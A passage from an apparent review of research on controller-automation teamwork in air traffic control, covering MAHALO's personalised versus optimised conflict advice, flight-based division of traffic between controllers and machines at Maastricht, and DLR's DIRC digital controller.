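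### An agent with its own optimum

The other half of MAHALO uses reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, tries out actions and learns from rewards. Like ACAS X, it gives each action a in a state s a value Q(s, a). But MAHALO's agent has no model of how aircraft and pilots behave, so it corrects its estimates after each attempt in a simulator:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

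Here r is the reward, and s′ and a′ are again the next state and the next action. The number γ sets how much later rewards count, and α sets how far one attempt can change the estimate. Suppose that an action has an estimated value of −8. The agent tries it, loses 4 points for the detour, and expects no further losses. If α is 0.5, the estimate rises to −6. (The numbers are invented.)

In the field studies, the agent adjusted a conventional program rather than choosing headings directly. The program treats aircraft like electric charges, so that other aircraft repel the one being steered and its destination attracts it.

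- The state included the positions, speeds and headings of the aircraft, together with an image of the traffic.
- The actions were settings for the program, mainly the separation to aim for and how far ahead to act.
- The reward favoured avoiding losses of separation and keeping the detour short.

The researchers also developed an agent that worked directly from the diagram and chose among six headings. Learning this from scratch takes many attempts, so the agent first trained on demonstrations by the conventional program.

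In 2021, Nunes and colleagues were still exploring a hybrid agent that would combine imitation and optimisation, with adjustable parameters to set how closely it followed the controller's preferences. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* uses "hybrid" to mean a system that detects conflicts with supervised learning and resolves them with reinforcement learning. In the field studies, the researchers prepared personal, group and optimised advice separately, without using either kind of hybrid, and showed the controllers one piece at a time.

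### Three answers to one conflict

In the crossing example, suppose that one controller usually turns A behind B and likes about 8 miles of separation, while most of his colleagues turn B behind A with the same margin. The optimised model aims for a tighter 6.6 miles, as it did in one of the Italian scenarios. The preferences are invented, but the geometry of the diagram determines the turns:

| Advice | Turn | Result | Closest distance |
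|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | A, 19 degrees right | A passes behind B | 8.2 miles |
| Group | B, 13 degrees left | B passes behind A | 8.0 miles |
| Optimised | B, 10 degrees left | B passes behind A | 6.5 miles |

All three are safe. The personal advice needs the largest turn, which an outsider might call inefficient, but the controller may have a reason for it, such as a restricted area to the left of B, or he may be used to it. A model that learns only from his choices copies them either way. The optimised advice disturbs the traffic least, but a controller who prefers 8 miles may find 6.5 too close and increase the turn.

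Group advice has a different weakness. If 60 per cent of controllers turn aircraft B and 40 per cent turn aircraft A, advice based on the most common solution will always seem strange to the other 40 per cent.

### The field studies in Italy and Sweden

The project's publications give the number of controllers in the two field studies as 34, 35 or 36. A total of 36 would fit the 1,296 training solutions, at 36 per person. Westin and colleagues analysed data from 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Most had far more experience than the controllers in MUFASA. The average was 21 years in Italy and 16.5 in Sweden.

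In a pre-test, the controllers solved their 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they returned to supervise an automated system that handled the routine traffic, detected conflicts and proposed a heading for one aircraft. Each controller worked through 18 short runs. Two conflicts, with tracks crossing at 68 and 134 degrees, each appeared once with every combination of three kinds of advice and three displays. The simplest display showed only a line for the proposed heading. The second added the Solution Space Diagram, and the third also included a short text explaining the solution and its target separation.

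Controllers in both countries made the final decision. They could accept the suggested heading, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its level instead. Only the Swedish controllers could reject the advice and instruct the other aircraft. Acceptance in that study is therefore weaker evidence of agreement, because an Italian controller might have preferred to turn the other aircraft but could not.

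The researchers measured acceptance, response time, and how far the final separation differed from the advised one. The controllers also rated their workload, their agreement with the advice, how well they understood it and how closely it resembled their own solution. The results for the kind of advice were mixed:

| Study and conflict | Agreement with the advice | Other significant effects |
|---|---|---|
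| Italy, 68 degrees | Optimised above personal and group | Smallest changes to the optimised advice |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No overall difference | Workload varied with the kind of advice |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Personal and optimised above group | Faster answers to personal than to group advice |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | Personal and group above optimised | Largest changes to the optimised advice |

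In the first Italian conflict, controllers changed the planned separation by an average of 0.5 miles when the advice was optimised and 1.6 miles when it was personal. With the simplest display, they rated the optimised advice as more similar to their own solutions than the personal advice, which was meant to imitate them. The imitation had evidently failed in this conflict, so the result is weak evidence against personal advice in general.

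Westin and colleagues offer two explanations. Each personal model was based on six solutions per conflict, and most controllers had varied the aircraft, the direction or the separation among those six. The optimised advice also differed greatly between the two countries, because the researchers had given the agent different options. In Italy it came 20 seconds into the run and aimed for a separation of 6.6 or 7.7 miles. In Sweden it came after 96 to 114 seconds and aimed for more than 10 miles. What the studies call optimal therefore depended on how the researchers set up the agent, and the Swedish controllers who disliked the advice in one conflict may have been responding reasonably to an unnecessarily wide turn.

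The evidence that MAHALO reduces workload is weak, although the SESAR Joint Undertaking lists this among the project's benefits. Workload differed between the kinds of advice in only one of the four comparisons. In that comparison, the largest gap, between personal and optimised advice, was not significant on its own.

The clearest sign that conformance matters came from a separate analysis, which compared controllers whose usual separation was close to that of the optimised advice with those who normally kept a different distance. In the second Italian conflict, when the text stated the target, the median change to the advised separation was zero in the closer group and 2.6 miles in the other. The closer group was also more likely to accept the advice.

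The researchers chose this split after noticing that the controllers fell into two clusters. They compared the groups on seven measures in four conflicts with three displays, which makes 84 comparisons, and about four of these would be significant by chance. They found eleven, ten of which favoured the closer group. The measures are related to one another, so this evidence is weaker than it looks, but the result would be surprising if separation preferences had no effect.

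### Showing the reasons

The researchers use the term transparency for how much the display reveals about the reasons for the advice, which is one part of legibility. They expected controllers to accept more advice when transparency was higher. Transparency had no significant overall effect on acceptance, and any trend was towards lower acceptance. In the second Italian conflict, agreement with the group advice rose as transparency increased, while agreement with the personal and optimised advice fell.

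Westin and colleagues explain that the diagram and the text made it easier to see the machine's target separation. A controller who preferred another distance then had a clear reason to change the advice. In this view, a good explanation helps controllers accept suitable advice and reject unsuitable advice, so a higher acceptance rate is the wrong test of an explanation. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project's summary for the EU's research database, makes the same point with a thought experiment. If a machine gives poor advice, an explanation ought to make controllers trust it less.

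This is persuasive, but the field studies could not confirm it because they had no independent measure of whether a controller was right to accept or change a solution. To find out whether explanations improve judgement, researchers would have to include some bad advice and see whether controllers catch more of it with the fuller display.

The explanations also didn't show why the advised heading was better than the one the controller had in mind, which is probably what controllers most needed to know. They showed that the heading was free of conflict and what separation it would produce. The controllers already understood most of the advice without help, perhaps because a simple conflict between two aircraft leaves little to explain. In Sweden, even with the simplest display, the middle half of the controllers' ratings for understanding mostly lay between 4 and 6 on a six-point scale.

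The SESAR Joint Undertaking draws a more favourable conclusion from TAPAS, another of its projects. It says the results helped to confirm that explainability is a key to trust and acceptance. The technology had succeeded in managing demand and capacity, and its developers planned to adapt it to separation. Both findings can be right, because people who balance traffic flows usually have more time to read an explanation than a controller facing a conflict minutes away.

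### Imitation or a second opinion

In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) drew twenty guidelines from the project. They conclude that personal advice with little explanation worked best, and that transparency is not required as long as the system does the right thing. The data only partly support this. Personal advice did well in Sweden but not in the first Italian conflict, and there was little sign that explanations helped or harmed. Another guideline is that advice based on the group's preferences has no added benefit, but in the second Swedish conflict controllers agreed with this group-based advice far more than with the optimised advice.

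A more serious problem is that the advice controllers considered right in these experiments was largely the advice that resembled their own solutions. Westin warns that conformance can increase acceptance and trust regardless of how well a system performs. If a controller habitually leaves too small a margin when aircraft cross at a shallow angle, a system that imitates the controller perfectly will propose the same margin and appear to confirm the habit.

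Imitation also loses the benefit of a second strategy. Comparing two solutions, as in Schmidt's debative cooperation, can reveal an error only if the solutions sometimes differ. A machine that reproduces the controller's choice could still reduce the workload, but it would be a poor substitute for the four-eye principle.

The case for imitation is strongest where several solutions are about equally good. If the controller would turn aircraft A, and turning aircraft B would save only a few seconds, recommending B gains little, and he may lose time working out the reason for it. He also has to monitor the result, which is easier when the aircraft do what he would have had them do. Advice he would not have thought of can add to his work, according to the CORDIS summary, because he has to assess it and compare it with his own plan.

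Advice can influence the controller's plan too. MAHALO always proposed turning a single aircraft, although some controllers prefer to turn both slightly. Once a proposal is on the screen, the controller judges the conflict with that proposal in mind. Cocchioni and colleagues therefore recommend giving advice before the controller has made up his mind. This would avoid disagreements between the controller and the system, but it would make the controller's judgment less independent of the advice.

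A solution should not be assumed to be optimal just because a machine calculated it. The Italian and Swedish versions had the same broad aims but produced very different separations. Before controllers replace a familiar solution, someone has to show that the new one is better, either by measuring delay and safety or by having instructors judge it, as in Project Bluebird.

The guidelines recommend a compromise in which the machine looks for the best solution, adapts it to the controller's preferences where that does no harm, and explains any departure from them. Westin and colleagues suggest starting with the preferred separation. Controllers could set this themselves, so the machine would not have to infer it from hundreds of examples. In the crossing example, a setting of 8 miles would change the optimised turn from 10 degrees to 13 and leave the choice of aircraft to the machine. This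 looks like the project's most practical idea, although the field studies did not test it.

In the 2015 follow-up to MUFASA, Westin and colleagues had proposed a system that would at first imitate the controller closely, then depart from his habits as he came to trust it, gradually teaching him better solutions. But trust earned by imitation is not evidence that the system's own solutions are good. The controller would also have to get used to a system whose behaviour keeps changing, and whoever relieved him at the end of the shift would have to work with one adapted to somebody else.

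Controllers may want to check the system's proposals even when it takes all their preferences into account. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that controllers were open to using the system but less keen to act on its proposals without inspecting them first. In the article, project coordinator Stefano Bonelli adds that a neural network has thousands of trainable parameters and that inspecting and certifying each one would be nearly impossible. The controller would then be the main check on the network's advice and would have to make that check in the few minutes before a conflict.

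## Delft and Maastricht: giving whole flights to the human or the machine

In MAHALO, the controller had to read and judge the machine's advice before it could reach an aircraft. Clark Borst, one of the Delft researchers on that project, has also worked with Gijs de Rooij and Eurocontrol's Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre on an arrangement that removes this step for some flights. Each flight in the sector is assigned to either the controller or the machine, which then does all the work on it, from finding conflicts to sending clearances. The Maastricht centre controls the airspace above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-west Germany. It handled 1.83 million flights in 2025 (EUROCONTROL, 2026).

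### Working in series and in parallel

When designers divide control by function, every conflict passes through the machine and then the controller. The machine might detect the conflict and narrow the solutions down to a few, and the controller then picks one and sends it. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) argue in *Flight-Based Control Allocation* that this often saves little work. A controller who has to check a solution may repeat most of the analysis, and may take longer than if he had solved the conflict himself. They compare the machine to a trainee who needs an experienced controller beside him. As the machine takes over more functions, the controller has little left to do except supervise, with the drawbacks that brings.

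Dividing the traffic by flight lets the controller and the machine each run complete control loops in parallel. The machine starts with routine flights, and engineers extend its share as it improves. Driverless cars have developed in a similar way, with very high automation inside certain areas that gradually expand. The controller still detects and resolves conflicts among his own flights, so he stays in practice. During the Covid-19 pandemic, when there was little traffic, controllers reported that their skills were eroding.

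Dividing traffic by flight is difficult because the flights share the same airspace. SAINTEX was given whole conflicts, but dividing by flight can leave the controller with aircraft A in the crossing example and the machine with aircraft B, and their solutions can again cancel each other out. De Rooij and colleagues accept that this division can only approximate parallel work, and much of their research concerns how to keep such split pairs rare and who should handle those that remain.

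### Flight-centric control

The Delft proposal draws on flight-centric control, a concept for human controllers first published in 2001. Flight-centric control removes the sectors within a large airspace and makes each controller responsible for particular flights all the way across it. Finck, in *A Roadmap for Transforming Traditional ATCO Teams into Collaborative Human-Machine Teams*, describes the tools this requires. If six sectors were merged, a controller who now has 10 to 15 aircraft would see 60 to 90, so a filter has to hide those that cannot affect the controller's own flights. An "allocation centre", which may be a program, a person or both, decides who receives each new flight.

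When different controllers are responsible for the two aircraft in a conflict, a program called the Less Impacted Flight Algorithm compares factors such as geometry, fuel, distance and time. It assigns the task of resolving the conflict to the controller whose aircraft a manoeuvre would affect least, and the other controller only observes. Finck reports that in validation exercises for Hungarian airspace, single controllers with good conflict tools had less work than they would have had in sectors, so the same number of people could handle more aircraft.

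De Rooij and colleagues keep the sectors, at least at first. A controller remains responsible for a block of airspace and everything in it, but delegates some of the flights to the machine. This is easier to introduce, but unlike in flight-centric control, the controller is also answerable for the machine's work.

### Which flights suit the machine

De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out how delegation would affect the controller's work. For *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, they observed two Maastricht controllers on duty for two hours each and combined their notes with earlier research. They found that controllers look for conflicts by comparing aircraft in pairs. Controllers first compare flight levels, which they can read from the labels, then check whether the tracks converge, and consider speed only if doubt remains. After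 finding a conflict, they decide whether to act or wait. If they act, they try to recall a routine solution and work out a new one only if none fits.

Flights that change level take more effort at the detection stage, because they pass through the levels of many other aircraft and their ground speed varies as they climb or descend. Flights that cross the sector at a constant level are the obvious ones to give to the machine, but this saves the controller little work because they already need little attention. A 1990s proposal to put problem-free flights into a separate group was likewise expected to bring only limited relief. To save the controller much work, the machine has to take flights that need some action, and these are also more likely to conflict with the flights the controller keeps.

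There are also few very simple flights. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025) counted 12 flights, or 14 per cent, with no planned change of level in a 25-minute sample of traffic over Belgium and Luxembourg. Including flights with changes of less than 5,000 feet raised the share to 36 per cent.

For the same dissertation, Maastricht controllers rated the complexity of a single flight that the researchers had added to a snapshot of real traffic. Their ratings differed, but they reliably agreed on the simplest and the most complex flights. The flight's possible interactions with others mattered most. A program that assigns flights therefore has to account for the surrounding traffic as well as the flight plan, although it may not need a separate setting for each controller. It may also have to reassign a flight partway through, since a climbing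 flight can become routine once it levels off.

The researchers tried several ways of deciding who assigns the flights. In their first experiment, a program only made suggestions. As a flight approached the sector, part of its label turned green if the program suggested the controller and blue if it suggested the machine. The controller clicked on the call sign to open a menu, where he chose to assume the flight himself or give it to the machine ("to auto"). The label then showed his choice. He could take the flight back at any time through the same menu. The colours came from Maastricht's own screens, where blue marks a flight inside the controller's area but under a colleague's control.

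### When a human's flight meets a machine's flight

De Rooij and colleagues call a conflict between flights with different owners a mixed conflict. Suppose in the crossing example the controller owns A, 40 miles from the crossing point, and the machine owns B, 42 miles from it. The aircraft will be less than 5 miles apart in 4 minutes 42 seconds. One of Maastricht's tools gives an alert up to 6 minutes before a loss of separation, so the controller can already see an alert. The last-resort alert comes 2 minutes before the loss, 2 minutes 42 seconds from now.

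The Delft papers and Finck's describe several rules for what happens next:

| Rule | Result in the example | What each side needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The controller resolves it with his own flight | A flies 9.07 miles further and passes behind B | The controller needs to know B's route and any planned change of level |
| The controller takes B back | B flies 5.07 miles further and passes behind A | He also needs to know what other traffic is near B |
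| The controller delegates A | The machine owns both and moves either | The machine needs any reason the controller had for A's present course |
| The machine proposes a solution | Nothing happens until he accepts, or it takes effect unless he refuses in time | He needs to know why the machine prefers it |
| The machine moves its own flight | B flies 5.07 miles further | The machine needs to know that A will hold its course, and he needs to know that B will not |
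| The owner of the less affected flight moves | The machine moves B, which loses 38 seconds where A would lose 68 | Both need to know whose task it is |

In their first experiment the researchers left every mixed conflict to the controller, because they assumed the machine would have no information about his plans. He could use any of the first three rules. This prevents the double solution, but it makes him responsible for a conflict in which he has probably neglected one of the aircraft. Controllers pay less attention to flights they do not control and update them less often in their picture of the traffic, so he may have to look B up again before he can safely instruct A. If he isn't allowed to take B back, he also has to accept the detour that is 4 miles and 30 seconds longer.

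Letting the machine steer around the controller's flights would spare him this work, but de Rooij and colleagues warn that the two may keep reacting to each other. If the machine delays B while the controller delays A, the conflict remains, as in the original example. If both then cancel their detours, they face the same conflict with less time to resolve it.

The flight-centric rule prevents this by naming one side in advance. It works less well when a machine owns one of the flights, because comparing fuel, distance and time leaves out the controller's other reasons, such as a restricted area beside B. Two human controllers can resolve this with a brief exchange, but a controller working with a machine needs a way to reverse the decision before the clearance goes out.

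It would be better to prevent mixed conflicts by giving A and B to the same owner before they enter the sector, but that isn't always possible. If A interacts with B, B with C and C with D, keeping every pair together means giving all four to one owner, and in dense traffic such a chain could include most of the flights in the sector. De Rooij and colleagues also suggest a standing agreement between controller and machine, like the letters of agreement in which neighbouring control units set how traffic crosses their boundary. It might, for example, keep the machine's flights to certain levels in a busy area, so that controller and machine could each predict the other's actions without checking first.

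### The first experiment: six controllers and 104 flights

Six Maastricht controllers, with an average of 15 years' experience, tried the shared sector in a simulator. The sector combined two real ones above the Netherlands and part of Germany, and the simulator replayed traffic from a day in February 2020. Over 95 minutes, 104 flights passed through, with 21 in the sector on average and 30 at the busiest moment. A Maastricht controller would normally handle 20 to 25 in a sector of that size. Sixty-seven of the flights left at the same level they had entered. There was no wind or radio, and the simulated pilots obeyed at once.

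The machine followed simple rules so that the controllers could predict it. It kept its own flights apart by changing their levels, and brought them to the right level for the next sector. It could not turn an aircraft or give it a direct route. The labels showed its clearances but not its plans.

Each controller received suggestions based on a different scheme, without knowing what it was. The researchers recorded who owned each flight and who issued each clearance. Every three minutes the controllers rated their workload from 0 to 100, and they answered questionnaires before and after the run.

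| Controller | Flights suggested for the machine | Share of flight time delegated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those changing level by more than 2,000 feet | 77% |
| 2 | Those changing level by 2,000 feet or less | 85% |
| 3 | Those entering through the eastern sector, Jever | 60% |
| 4 | Those entering through the western sector, Delta | 88% |
| 5 | None | 80% |
| 6 | All | 77% |

The suggestions had little effect. The controller who was advised to keep every flight gave the machine slightly more flights than the one who was advised to delegate them all. Only controller 3 tried to follow his scheme, after noticing that the machine had one whole sector. He found it difficult to handle a single flight of his own among the machine's, so he handed flights over to the machine as they crossed into its sector.

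Most of the controllers divided the work in a way the researchers had not planned. They gave a flight a direct route and then handed it to the machine, often within a minute. *Flight Allocation in Shared Human-Automation en-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Borst and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that they delegated most flights once these had a direct path free of conflicts. As a result, the controllers owned flights for only 23 per cent of the total flight time but issued 51 per cent of the clearances. The work was again partly divided by function, with the human choosing the route and the machine managing the levels. The controllers said they would have delegated more if the machine had been able to give direct routes.

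Workload ratings showed no significant correlation with the share of flights delegated to the machine. Traffic was light for a controller with a machine to help, and the absence of radio made the work easier still, so there may have been little workload to remove. The experiment also had no run without the machine for comparison. Most controllers nevertheless felt afterwards that the machine had reduced their workload.

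Beforehand, the controllers reported high trust in automation in general, but after ten minutes of training they were suspicious of this machine. By the end, having watched it work, most trusted it again and found it at least somewhat useful. Only one felt that he and the machine had worked as a team. Their main complaint was that it did not show where it would start and end a climb or descent. Its actions rarely surprised them, but several took flights back shortly before a descent to avoid being surprised.

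All the controllers wanted to keep complex climbing and descending flights. Three rejected a division by sector outright because they thought the choice should depend on the traffic. Most would have welcomed a program that assigned flights for them, if it did so sensibly. The experiment cannot show which scheme is best, because it had six participants and each used a different one. It does show that experienced controllers will give a machine most of their traffic in calm conditions and will choose those flights themselves.

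### Two better-informed schemes

For the last experiment in his dissertation, de Rooij therefore compared two schemes directly and took the choice away from the controllers. Fourteen controllers handled the same 25 minutes of traffic twice, once under each scheme, and half started with each scheme. The traffic was the sample from Belgium and Luxembourg, with 88 flights and up to 35 at a time.

- The flow-based scheme gave the machine flights changing level by less than 5,000 feet, together with the arrivals and departures of Amsterdam airport. This came to 51 per cent.
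- The interaction-based scheme simulated every flight in advance, along its planned route and along a direct one. Where two flights would come within 10 miles of each other, it tried to give both to the same owner, while keeping the division near 50 per cent.

The machine could now also give direct routes, and it marked mixed conflicts on the screen 8 minutes before separation would be lost. In the crossing example, the warning would come when A was 66 miles from the crossing point and B was 68. The controller still had to resolve the conflict, and this time he could maneuver only his own flight.

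Controllers preferred the interaction-based scheme, and it was slightly more efficient. This supports keeping related flights together, although the gain was small for a program that has to predict all the traffic in advance. De Rooij also concluded that the machine should be able to issue every kind of instruction a controller can, and should use the same letters of agreement. It still could not assign headings, and such differences cause mixed conflicts because one owner's plan relies on something the other cannot or will not do.

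Verkade (2026), in *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator for a shared human-automation air traffic control*, replaced the advance simulation with a program that assigns each flight one minute before it enters the airspace. The program counts the aircraft that the flight is likely to interact with, along its planned route and along a direct route, and uses the lower number. In the standard setting, a flight with five or more is complex and provisionally goes to the controller, while the others go to the machine. But if either side has less than 25 per cent of the flights, it receives the new one. Otherwise, the flight switches sides if more than 70 per cent of the interacting aircraft belong to the other side.

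Suppose a flight interacts with four others, so that it counts as basic. If the controller owns three of the four, or 75 per cent, he receives the flight. If he owns two, the flight stays with the machine, and two possible mixed conflicts remain. In this version, the machine may resolve these conflicts itself by changing the level of its own aircraft. A drawback of the check on minimum shares is that it can give the machine a complex flight merely because its share is below the minimum.

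In simulations with real traffic and no controller, the program consistently assigned the more complex flights to the human side and kept the numbers balanced. Two professional controllers then tried it. They could reassign any flight and often did, and they had little trust in the program or the machine. Two people are too few to judge the design, but controllers in the first experiment had also overruled the suggestions they were given. Even a good count of interactions evidently doesn't capture everything controllers consider when deciding what to hand over.

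### What Maastricht has in service

The tools Maastricht's controllers already use leave the decisions to them. The tool that gives the 6-minute alert follows each aircraft's cleared route. It also lets the controller test a level or heading, and marks unsafe choices in the menu he uses to send clearances. Another tool, VERA, shows how close two flights he selects will come if they stay on their present tracks. Under certain restrictions, the planning controller may send a clearance by data link to relieve the executive controller. The changed item is then briefly highlighted in magenta on the executive's screen to show what the planner has done. de Rooij and colleagues suggest that the same signal might often be enough for a machine's clearances.

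The centre's planned next step is ARGOS (ATC Real Ground-breaking Operational System). EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* presents it as the vision for Maastricht's next-generation control system, one that will go beyond detecting conflicts. Verkade describes three stages. In the first, ARGOS proposes solutions and efficient routes. In the second, it sends them by data link once the controller approves. In the third, it handles basic traffic without supervision and is solely responsible for it, while controllers keep the complex flights.

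The controller and machine work in parallel only in the third stage. In the first two they work in series, an arrangement that de Rooij and colleagues criticise, although they too expect advanced algorithms to begin as advisers because the law does not yet allow more. MUAC's own presentation, *ARGOS*, also criticises systems in which operators merely monitor highly automated decisions, and says that engineers develop these without enough regard for operators' needs. In January 2026 Verkade still described ARGOS as under research and development. A more modest project, EIGER, has brought airlines' data on their preferred flight paths into the centre's information system for controllers to use, according to ATC Network's *AVTECH and EUROCONTROL to Demonstrate Operational Data Exchange*.

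### Does the controller stay in the loop?

A controller in a shared sector still detects the conflicts involving his own flights, chooses the solutions and sees the results, which should protect his skill better than supervision would. But he doesn't have the same picture of the machine's flights. Although they knew they were still responsible for the blue flights, all six controllers in the first experiment said they paid less attention to them, much as they would to flights they had already transferred to another sector.

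One mixed conflict came close enough to set off the short-term alert. The controller had not noticed it because the machine's aircraft had emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft". The controllers avoided all the other mixed conflicts in good time, so the arrangement usually worked. But a controller who has to resolve mixed conflicts must either watch the machine's flights closely enough to find them or rely on an alert. The 8-minute warning in the later experiment is a sensible remedy, though the controller then depends on the machine to know when to look.

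None of the published results shows what happens when the machine fails. The researchers programmed the first machine to be "perfect", and its reliability helped to win the controllers' trust. At an average moment in that experiment, it was responsible for about 16 of the 21 flights. If it had stopped working, the controller would have had to take over about 16 aircraft he had hardly been looking at. Even at a normal shift change, a controller needs a minute or two to form a first picture of the traffic, and he has a colleague beside him who can explain it.

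The problem grows if the centre uses the time saved to give each controller more traffic, which is one of the purposes of ARGOS. In the fourteen-controller experiment, the sector held up to 35 flights at once. Maastricht limits one executive controller in that combined airspace to 20 flights for sustained periods and 24 at peaks. A controller handling half of the 35 flights would be well within the limit, but if the machine failed, he would have all 35, which is 11 more than the peak limit. He might still have some time, because the machine cleared its flights only to levels where it predicted no conflict for the next 8 minutes. But a flight cleared 7 minutes before the failure would have only 1 minute of that margin left.

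Partial failures may be more common than complete ones. ARGOS is meant to return a flight to the controller when it cannot handle a situation, so the flight will be difficult and the controller will know little about it. An experiment could measure how long controllers need to take over such a flight, and whether showing them ARGOS's plans beforehand shortens that time.

Finck's plan for flight-centric control would separate the human's flights from the machine's more completely. A digital controller would first join a single human, as in the German DIRC project. In a later stage, the human's screen would show only the flights he controls. He could not supervise the machine's flights, and Finck concludes that he could not be liable for them. The system would have to warn him before transferring a flight to him and make sure he understood the situation. That works for a planned handover, but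 a machine that has failed completely may be unable to give the warning.

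## DIRC: a digital controller as the second member of the team

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has built a prototype of the digital controller in Finck's plan, called the Digital Interactive Reliable Controller (DIRC). It developed DIRC in the LOKI project (April 2022 to March 2026; Bruder, Schulze Kissing and colleagues, 2024, *LOKI*). DIRC takes charge of whole flights, as the machine does in the Delft proposal, but DLR was responding to a shortage of controllers. Böhm, Meier and colleagues, in *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working*, put the European shortfall at about 700. DLR wants one person to be able to run a sector that now needs two.

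### One controller with six tools

Controllers already work alone when traffic is light, for example at night. DLR's concept of single controller operations would make this normal in heavier traffic. The first trial, in autumn 2023, tested assistance tools and did not include DIRC. *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (Hunger, Böhm and colleagues, 2025) describes how seven German and Austrian controllers worked a simulated sector over north-west Germany, both alone and in a team of two. Traffic was 40 or 80 per cent of declared capacity, the maximum number of flights allowed in the sector in a given period. The researchers stopped at 80 per cent because they assumed it would feel like a full load to controllers who knew neither the sector nor the system.

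A controller working alone had six tools. One highlighted aircraft that would be in conflict within five minutes, and another accepted neighbouring sectors' requests if they caused no conflict. A third listed flights by time left before they had to leave the sector, and a fourth calculated a new trajectory on request. A heat map showed where traffic would become dense, and sounds announced events such as a new arrival.

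| | Two controllers, 40% | One controller, 40% | Two controllers, 80% | One controller, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Losses of separation, all runs | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong exit levels per run | 4.3 | 5.8 | 10 | 9.3 |
| Controller's speaking time on the radio per run | 395 s | 48 s | 608 s | 55 s |

Hunger and colleagues conclude that one controller can handle up to 80 per cent of declared capacity as safely as two. However, the single controllers could reach every aircraft by data link, and the simulated pilots answered about as quickly as they would have by voice. The last row of the table shows how much talking this saved. The researchers call data link the main reason for the result and expect that it would help teams too, so the trial can't show how much the tools contributed. There were too few losses of separation for a statistically significant difference,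 and the simulated pilots and neighbouring controllers deliberately left mistakes uncorrected, which raised the number of errors.

The gain in productivity is also smaller than it first appears, because two controllers don't handle twice the traffic of one. If a team can handle 60 flights an hour, a single controller at 80 per cent of that handles 48, which is 60 per cent more than the team's 30 per person. Hunger and colleagues cite an estimate that a second controller adds 60 per cent to a sector's capacity. On that estimate, one controller without any help could handle 60 ÷ 1.6, or 37.5 flights an hour, so data link and the tools together added about 10 flights an hour.

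The evidence on workload is contradictory. A question about workload appeared on the screen every three minutes, and controllers answered it faster when working alone (6.6 seconds against 8.3). The researchers took this as a sign that controllers were less busy alone. In a questionnaire after the same trial, however, the controllers rated working alone as slightly more demanding.

A second trial, with twelve controllers and two traffic levels above 80 per cent of capacity, reversed the first of these results. In *The Impact of Single Controller Operation vs. Dual-Operator Setups on Workload*, Hunger and Materne (2025) found that controllers took significantly longer to answer when alone, which by the reasoning of the first trial means they were busier. The ratings did not differ significantly. When traffic rose by 10 per cent, workload rose less for single controllers (10 per cent) than for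 teams (14 per cent), but this does not show which setup had the higher workload.

Böhm and colleagues concede that the many new tools created extra work. When a tool highlights a conflict, the controller must still solve it and send the instruction. DLR therefore turned to a system that itself sends instructions to aircraft.

### What DIRC does on its own

Engel, Jung and Wozny (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness of the "Digital Air Traffic Controller"*, describe four functions:

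- Flight handling accepts an aircraft as it enters the sector, changes its level and transfers it to the next sector.
- Traffic assessment estimates how the situation is developing and whether one of DIRC's flights is becoming too complex for it.
- Conflict detection and resolution finds conflicts and works out how to keep the aircraft apart.
- Attention guidance alerts the human to events that need immediate action.

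A central decision module turns the results into instructions, which DIRC sends by data link without needing the controller's approval for each one.

DLR calls DIRC an AI-based system. Its trajectory tool in the 2023 trial, TraGAT, is a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate solutions, scores them, and varies and recombines the best ones over several rounds. Engineers program the scoring, and the search needs no training data, so the AI label doesn't imply that DIRC learned to control traffic from examples.

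Ngoune Tsaka (2026), in *Evaluation of a Reinforcement Learning-Based System for Mid-Term Conflict Resolution*, compared TraGAT with a learned alternative on five conflicts, and both resolved all five. The learned program took about 10 milliseconds and TraGAT 200, a difference that hardly matters when a conflict is minutes away. TraGAT saved an average of 71 kilograms of fuel, compared with 27 for the learned program, but its routes often departed considerably from the flight plans. With settings that kept it closer to the original routes, it saved only 1.2 kilograms.

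Controllers may well prefer the less economical routes. *Collaborative Air Traffic Control* (Gerdes, Wüstenbecker and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop in which eight controllers preferred solutions like those a human would choose, which put safety first, cause little delay and follow the sector's familiar patterns. *Identifying Potential Conflicts and Corresponding Resolutions in the Upper Airspace* (Renkhoff, 2025) extracts past conflicts and their solutions from recorded traffic so that later systems can adapt to how controllers work. Such adaptation would bring DIRC closer to MAHALO, but it remains a task for future research.

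### Who takes which flight

DIRC takes the flights that are within its ability, and the human takes the rest. Diedrich (2026) lists the fixed limits in *Vergleich verschiedener Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen in der Flugsicherung*, a student thesis at DLR. DIRC can only control aircraft with a working data link, and Diedrich assumes that it stays out of military training areas. DIRC should give up a flight in an emergency, and at the latest when TCAS or the controller's short-term conflict alert goes off.

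Other limits depend on the traffic. A flight may become too difficult because it is heading into a crowded part of the sector or will probably conflict with another aircraft. Gerdes and colleagues propose measuring this difficulty from the risk of conflict, the number of aircraft in each part of the airspace and the usual traffic flows. Engel and colleagues do not say how difficult a flight must be before DIRC gives it up, whereas Verkade's program has a stated threshold that others can test and criticise.

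In a simpler version that Böhm and colleagues showed to controllers and other experts, DIRC controls all aircraft above flight level 365. The experts liked the clear division, but found it complicated when the human has to act quickly. For instance, an aircraft that loses cabin pressure at level 390 descends as fast as it can, and control would pass from DIRC to the human during the descent.

The division of work can change during operation. The controller can delegate a flight to DIRC and take it back immediately, which DLR calls "cancel delegation". DIRC can return a flight on its own initiative ("redelegation"), giving the reason, or ask the controller to approve an action. SAINTEX could do neither. Controllers in a DLR study wanted DIRC to return flights automatically in an emergency or if it found no solution to a conflict. They also considered two clicks too many for a handover.

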